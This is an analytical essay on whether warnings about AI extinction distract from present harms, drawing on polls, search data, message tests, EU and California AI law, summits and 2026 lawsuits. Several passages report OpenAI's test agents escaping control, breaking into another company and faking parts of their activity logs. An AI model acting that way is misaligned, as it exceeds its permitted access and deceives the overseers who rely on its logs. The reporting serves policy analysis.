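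The researcher also estimated how the public's interest in existential risk affected its interest in 14 other topics, using Google searches from January 2022 onwards and allowing for interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Searches for "AI ethics" also fell, and searches for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI companies, also rose. The other ten estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Talk of extinction may make its critics better known without making people more interested in the harms they want to discuss, though four estimates are far too few to establish this.

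The method assumes that nothing else affects both kinds of search. A lawsuit by novelists against an AI company, for example, could lead people to search for copyright in a week when nobody was discussing extinction. The estimate would then wrongly suggest that the two topics compete. The researcher accepted that the assumption was unrealistic and called the result weak evidence.

Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around or soon after the 2023 warnings. The warnings therefore did not silence them, but some of the new followers may have come for the dispute about extinction rather than for news about biased software.

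Groups working on present harms also kept receiving grants. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so a change in their priorities might not have been visible yet. The researcher concluded only that there was some reason to think no distraction had happened so far. He also thought people should argue about the size of the risks instead, since agreement on that would end the dispute about distraction.

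Spending on catastrophic risk has grown enormously since then. This supports the claim that warnings draw money away from present harms only if some of that money would otherwise have gone to present harms. A foundation that aims to prevent catastrophes might have spent it on pandemics instead. A better test would follow funders who support both kinds of work and see what they cut when they spend more on catastrophic risk. None of the evidence so far comes from such a test.

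### Do companies warn in order to distract?

A company can warn sincerely and still distract people, or warn cynically and fail to. The version about intentions therefore needs its own evidence.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps and questions each of them. One step is that talk of extinction creates hype and investment. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster pace of development then made people worry about extinction. Another step is that hype leads people to neglect present harms. This doesn't follow, because a product with more users also attracts more complaints. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but it notes that companies' recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms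 that affect their brands.

Companies have also made the distraction argument. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate challenges. Meta was building advanced AI, and strict rules for future systems might have cost it a great deal. Whether a company benefits from talk of extinction therefore depends on which rules it most wants to avoid.

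In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development of advanced AI. Actually slowing down would be an expensive way to market their products, but calling for a slowdown is not, and an agreed slowdown might also protect the leading companies from competitors. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a *Politico* poll from that month in which about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say. Another 26% thought the warnings were meant to make the products seem more powerful or important. These figures measure public trust in the companies, whose motives remain unproven. If the warnings were meant to distract people from present harms, they have not worked very well, since OpenAI still faces dozens of lawsuits over self-harm.

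### Public opinion after the warnings of autumn 2026

The warnings of autumn 2026, which came after the break-in by OpenAI's agents, reached far more people than any experiment could. One researcher left Anthropic over fears for humanity's future. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

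Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned at the end of September that future AI could threaten human survival. If such fears crowded out concern about present harms, the share of people who expected AI to harm them in daily life should have fallen since March. That share was 53%, compared with 55% in the same pollster's March survey, reported in Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), a difference small enough to be chance.

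Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

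Worry about jobs was already growing before the autumn. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals with this worry has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. If fear of extinction distracts people from present harms, the effect should be easiest to see on the left, yet most Democrats in the October poll still called protecting workers highly important.

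Polls like these can't rule out distraction, because there is no comparison group that heard no warnings. Concern about daily life might have risen in the autumn without them. Question wording also makes a large difference. In March, YouGov found that only 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 84% concerned about technology's effect on misinformation. The gap between that 41% and the 73% in September doesn't measure the effect of the warnings, because the March question was about any technology ending humanity and the September question was about future AI potentially threatening it.

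People can also worry about something without treating it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 voters from May and June, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. If so few voters prioritize AI, its present harms probably lose more attention to wars and prices than to the risk of extinction.

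### Which warnings make people want to act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked whether present harms move people more than extinction does. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The test worked as follows:

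1. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition.
2. They did this 15 times with different sets of four, so across the whole survey each message appeared about 3,500 times.
3. The researchers scored each message by how often people picked it as best and as worst.

In a simplified version of the scoring, a message's score is the percentage of viewers who pick it as best minus the percentage who pick it as worst, so 40% best and 15% worst gives 25 points. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk had the lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

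Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, and their paper makes clear that they fear catastrophe. They had no obvious reason to want warnings of extinction to do badly in their test, which makes that result more believable. But they recommend campaigning on everyday harms, and the test supports this recommendation less strongly than they suggest.

Each theme was represented by only three messages. Mental health scored badly largely because of one, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, and without it the theme's average was zero. Better writing might also have raised the score for existential risk. The scores are relative, so one theme has to come last even if all six persuade people. Nobody checked whether participants went on to sign anything. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them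 as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test also took place almost a year before the warnings of autumn 2026, and those warnings may have made extinction seem less remote.

Google search data are consistent with the test. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. When newspapers reported Adam Raine's suicide in August 2025, searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and so did searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced, but they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that this explains reactions to AI. Their explanation also has to account for interest in the suicide story, which reminds people of death too, though a parent can imagine a child's suicide much more easily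 than the end of humanity.

### Campaigning on one harm for the sake of another

Trippenbach and colleagues propose that campaigners start with everyday harms and use public anger about them to win rules that also protect against catastrophe. Concern about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability for companies and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also apply to much more dangerous systems. They compare this strategy with environmental politics, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single cause. They also warn that politicians might stop at superficial measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

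Some people who fear extinction think campaigns about present harms could backfire, because voters may believe the problem is solved once chatbots are safer for teenagers, and politicians who dislike work on bias may become hostile to anything called "AI safety". The campaigns would then draw attention away from extinction risk, an effect that Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion doesn't cover.

Campaigning on one harm mainly because of another can be honest, since people often support a policy for more than one reason. A cyclist may ask for a lower speed limit outside a school because it would protect the children, although the cyclist's main concern is their own safety on the way to work. Nobody is deceived as long as the limit does protect the children. In the same way, a parent who signs a petition for testing chatbots gets what the petition promised if the tests make chatbots safer for teenagers,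 even if the organiser is mainly worried about a different harm.

A campaign becomes misleading if it exaggerates the harm. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They then recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". Nobody knows how often chatbots contribute to suicides. A campaign that relies on parents overestimating the danger exploits their mistake, even if everything in its leaflets is true.

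Offering a remedy that doesn't fit the harm is also misleading. Suppose a petition shows a grieving family but supports a law that only limits the computing power companies may use to train future models. The law might be good, but it would do nothing about the chatbot that teenagers use today, and parents who signed to protect their children would have reason to feel used.

Campaigners can avoid most of this by stating both reasons, for example that testing would protect children now and everyone later. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy, but few parents who sign a petition will have read it. Hiding the second reason is also risky, because many Americans already suspect AI companies of using fear for their own ends and could easily suspect campaigners of the same. The safest measures to campaign for are those worth having even if the chance of AGI were zero, since supporters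 would then get what they signed up for even if the organisers are wrong about catastrophe.

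## How have the two motives shaped law and policy?

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with present harms and possible catastrophes through separate rules, even within a single law. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, has one set of duties for uses of AI that can hurt people now, such as hiring, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. California passed two laws in autumn 2025, two weeks apart. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from the largest models, and SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners.

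| Rules | Main motive | Applies to | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk uses | Present harm | AI for hiring, exams, loans and similar uses | Manage risks, check training data for bias, keep logs, allow human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act: systemic risk | Mainly catastrophe | The most capable general-purpose models, normally above 10²⁵ training operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, guard against theft, report serious incidents | In application since August 2025 |
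| SB 53 | Catastrophe | Models above 10²⁶ training operations | Publish safety plans and reports, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 243 | Present harm | Companion chatbots | Keep a suicide-prevention protocol, remind minors to take breaks | In force since January 2026; yearly reports from July 2027 |

An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, so 10²⁶ is 100 trillion trillion of them.

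### One European law, two timetables

The AI Act's high-risk rules cover uses such as analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). They are meant to protect people like the women whom a biased hiring tool rejects. The Act's systemic-risk rules apply to the companies that train the largest models. An official code of practice names four risks that those companies must always consider: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Manipulation is a present worry as well as a future one, so the systemic-risk rules also serve people who don't fear catastrophe.

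The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Stand-alone systems such as hiring tools now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than planned. AI that serves as a safety component in other products has until August 2028. The duties for models with systemic risk already applied, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them in August 2026.

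There is no sign that fear of catastrophe caused the delay, although critics of extinction talk had predicted a similar outcome, in which rules for today's harms would wait while rules for larger dangers went ahead. *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, a summary by another law firm, Loyens & Loeff, attributes the delay to the need to have technical standards and support ready before enforcement starts. The Commission had also proposed the change as part of a plan to simplify digital rules for business. High-risk duties fall on far more companies than the duties for the largest models, so they probably met more resistance.

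The amendments also addressed some of AI's current harms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new banned practices and a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. To find out whether a tool rejects too many Black applicants, a developer has to know which applicants are Black, and privacy law can make that information hard to use. Since 2 December 2026, AI-generated content has also needed a machine-readable label, which could help people check a suspicious election video. The EU has postponed its protection for job applicants, but AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act keeps its basic approach of matching rules to risks.

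### Two laws in one state

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk by its size and its cause. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of property damage, not counting a fall in share prices. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

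This definition leaves out most of the harms that people have measured so far. Suppose a chatbot contributed to the deaths of 60 teenagers in 60 separate conversations. SB 53 would not treat these deaths as a catastrophe because, although there were more than 50, they did not result from a single incident. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) deals with this kind of case. A company that runs a companion chatbot must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

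The word "knows" weakens that protection, because a company that never finds out its users' ages owes them fewer reminders. The California Senate Judiciary Committee has since analysed a bill that would expand SB 243 by changing when that law's duties apply.

The laws also differ in who can enforce them. Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with revenues above $500 million a year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

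SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower" than the earlier bill and very light-touch. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 further after lobbying by the technology industry. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

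An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits by outside experts from 2030, and an earlier draft of SB 243 would have required regular independent audits, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of each bill. Neither requirement is in the final text. Auditors could have helped with both kinds of harm, but the requirements were dropped despite having two possible groups of supporters.

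Other states have copied California's law on catastrophic risk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states with laws on safety plans and incident reporting for the most powerful models.

### Is it a false choice?

Law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argued in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, published in Lawfare in April 2024, that governments don't have to choose between addressing present harms and future ones. They give examples of measures that address both. Red-teaming can catch insults and racist answers, and reveal whether a model contains dangerous information or is easy to manipulate. Corporate governance rules can make AI companies obey today's laws and discourage a race to release unsafe models. Liability for self-driving car accidents can teach companies to test carefully in general.

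They also argue that people who care little about discrimination may support regulation because they fear catastrophe, and that once a law exists, legislators can amend it to meet new threats instead of starting again. But an existing law is also easier to postpone or weaken, as the EU's experience shows. Amendments can strengthen a law too. After its agents broke into another company in July 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

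Incident reporting is a good test of the claim because California requires it for both purposes. Broadly, a company reports an event it notices to a state office, and officials use the reports to decide what needs to change.

| Step | Under SB 243 | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The company notices an event | A user expresses suicidal thoughts and gets a referral to a crisis service | A model causes serious harm, or deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely |
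| The company reports | The year's total number of referrals, with its protocols | Each incident, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| The state receives the report | Office of Suicide Prevention | Office of Emergency Services |
| The public can see | Data from the companies' reports | A yearly anonymised summary, due from January 2027 |
| Officials can respond | By looking for trends and comparing protocols | By investigating a fault before it causes something worse |

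The procedure is much the same, but the two purposes need different information. To reduce a common harm, officials need to know how often it happens. If a company's crisis referrals rise from 50,000 one year to 80,000 the next, while its users increase from 10 million to 16 million, the rate stays at five per 1,000 users. SB 243 doesn't require companies to report their number of users, and it prohibits them from adding anything to the report beyond the listed items. Officials will therefore have trouble telling whether a chatbot has more referrals because it is more dangerous or because it has more users. The earlier draft would also have required a count of how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide, which is closer to what a parent would want to know.

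Officials need detailed reports of near misses to prevent rare disasters. SB 53 did not capture its first important near miss, a break-in by OpenAI's agents. A state emergency official told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four types of critical incident apply only if someone has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But the deception must also make a catastrophe materially more likely and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

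Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53's sponsor, Scott Wiener, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends SB 53's basic method of letting companies design their own precautions while the state checks what they report. Ziosi accepts that California must make sure it hears about serious incidents, since the method depends on this.

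The two kinds of report also need different levels of secrecy. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child needs public figures. Officials who learn how a model escaped its controls may want to keep the details private in case someone copies the method. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. A single office could handle both kinds of report, but it would need two forms and two rules on publication. Tokson and colleagues are right that the two motives share this tool, but legislators shouldn't assume that building it for one purpose will serve the other.

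### Where the aims pull apart

Limits based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, are one source of conflict between the two motives. A small program that ranks CVs might take 10¹⁸ operations to train, 100 million times fewer than SB 53's threshold, but it could still treat thousands of applicants unfairly. Rules for particular uses can miss models that are still being tested. A law that applied only to AI for hiring, lending or teaching would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which were experimental models in the company's own test.

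When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost without considering whether anyone was using them for critical decisions. The EU has both kinds of rule, some based on the model itself and others on how it is used. A legislature can do the same if it has time to write both, but if it writes only one kind, it will still need the other.

Open model weights are harder to compromise on. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. If a company publishes them, a university can examine the model for bias, a hospital can use it without sending patients' records to anyone else, and small firms depend less on a few large suppliers. But publication worries people concerned about catastrophe, because nobody can take the weights back. If researchers later find that the model can help to make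 a biological weapon, the company can shut down its own service but can't delete the copies that other people have downloaded.

People who work on present harms don't all favour openness, since open models can produce fake images without any company to stop them. Tokson and colleagues suggest that laws on immediate harms might deter open-source development, which they count as a possible benefit. The AI Act takes a middle position by excusing open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

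### From Bletchley to New Delhi

International summits have shifted their focus away from catastrophe, but not simply towards present harms. Discussions at Bletchley Park in November 2023 leaned towards extreme risks. There, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but also mentioned bias and privacy. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. California later made a similar promise a legal duty through SB 53, after its drafters noted that the voluntary reports were not consistent enough.

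France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. The final statement was mostly about access to AI, innovation, work and the environment. Some of these are present concerns, but widening access to AI is a different aim from preventing it from hurting people. The United States and Britain didn't sign it. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

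Days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said that it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new purpose reflects both motives, since it includes a possible catastrophe (an attack with a biological weapon) and crimes that already have victims. In June 2025, the American government also dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

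India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026 and organised it around people, planet and progress. Spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries, had become a main theme. Over these three years, the hope of economic growth was the strongest competitor to both motives. It probably did more to delay Europe's rules on AI in hiring than warnings about extinction did.

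### Jobs and new alliances

Early in 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht predicted that jobs would dominate the politics of AI. People notice when they or their neighbours lose work, and politicians already know how to campaign on it. Leicht's *AI Policy & Labor Politics* argues that every other subject, including catastrophic risk, will probably get fewer headlines and less time in Congress as a result.

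Leicht saw three options for people campaigning against catastrophe, each with a cost:

- They could join workers who feel threatened by AI, as some did when they sought the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for SB 1047. This would bring popular support but make it harder to influence a government close to the technology industry.
- They could side with the people building AI, many of whom also expect it to transform the world. A public backlash might then turn against them too.
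- They could stay out of the dispute and offer technical advice to everyone, but politicians might see little reason to spend effort on their proposals.

Leicht also expected trouble on the American right. President Trump had promised his voters jobs, while many of his supporters in the technology industry wanted to automate as much work as possible.

The Republican senator Josh Hawley has sponsored a bill for each motive, both with Democrats. In autumn 2025 he and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make companies report layoffs caused by AI. He and Richard Blumenthal also proposed government testing of the most advanced systems.

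Concern about present harms can also protect laws meant to prevent catastrophe. In November 2025, California's Attorney General announced that 36 state attorneys general from both parties had opposed a plan to override state laws on AI risks and had emphasised the dangers to children (*Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). A broad enough version of the plan, had Congress passed it, might have overridden SB 53 along with the laws on chatbots.

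By September 2026, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) could describe American opinion-makers as a range of factions rather than two opposing sides. It is hard to tell how much of this came from fear for jobs, because worry about children and distrust of technology companies push opinion in the same direction. Contrary to Leicht's expectation, concern about jobs has not crowded out concern about safety. Public worry about work was growing, but the biggest political events of autumn 2026 were about AI agents that had escaped control.

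### The American autumn of 2026

President Trump's position changed several times in ten weeks. The Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026) reported that he had dismissed the fear of AI destroying humanity. On 4 October he announced a task force on superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (October 2026). In early November he told reporters that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

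A president can want a task force and voluntary precautions without wanting binding rules, so these statements are less contradictory than they sound. But they gave companies little idea of what the government would require. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Congress had not regulated the technology either, though Democrats won control of it in November and stressed the need for regulation. Campaigners and states turned to the courts instead.

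On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new AI models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). Swenson describes them as online safety and consumer groups. Such groups usually campaign on present harms, but these four are asking for the remedy that people who fear extinction have wanted for years.

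Their case rests on California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, such as computers, and they cite both past cyberattacks and a possible permanent loss of control. They also say the threat has forced them to divert resources from other planned work, which is a version of the distraction claim made by groups that want to prevent catastrophe. This is weak evidence, though, because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, so they have a legal reason to say their resources were diverted.

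Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to rights shared by a whole community. He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). A company spokesman replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

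Bonta relies on the unfair competition law and public nuisance law, both much older than modern AI. The competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI's foundation and its business would owe $200,000 each, too little to matter to either. If it instead counted each of a million misled customers, they would owe $2.5 billion each. Bonta also wants court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices, and these may matter more than the fines.

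States had already used similar laws against harms to chatbot users. At least eight were suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had hurt children, given dangerous medical advice or encouraged people to kill themselves, Boone reports. The Florida Attorney General based one complaint on public nuisance and the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. These suits are the best support so far for Tokson and colleagues' view of liability, because the same legal ideas can apply to a chatbot that encourages suicide and an agent that breaks into another company. But liability usually comes after the harm, so it is a poor defence against a disaster after which no lawsuit is possible.

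The two November lawsuits would have different effects on people whom AI harms now. If California wins, OpenAI would have to control its test agents better, which would protect companies like Hugging Face this year and could also matter if later agents are more dangerous. If the nonprofits win, the models already on sale would apparently remain on sale, along with the hiring tools and chatbots that run on them. A ban on new models could also delay fixes. Anthropic, for example, roughly halved sycophancy in relationship advice by releasing a new model.
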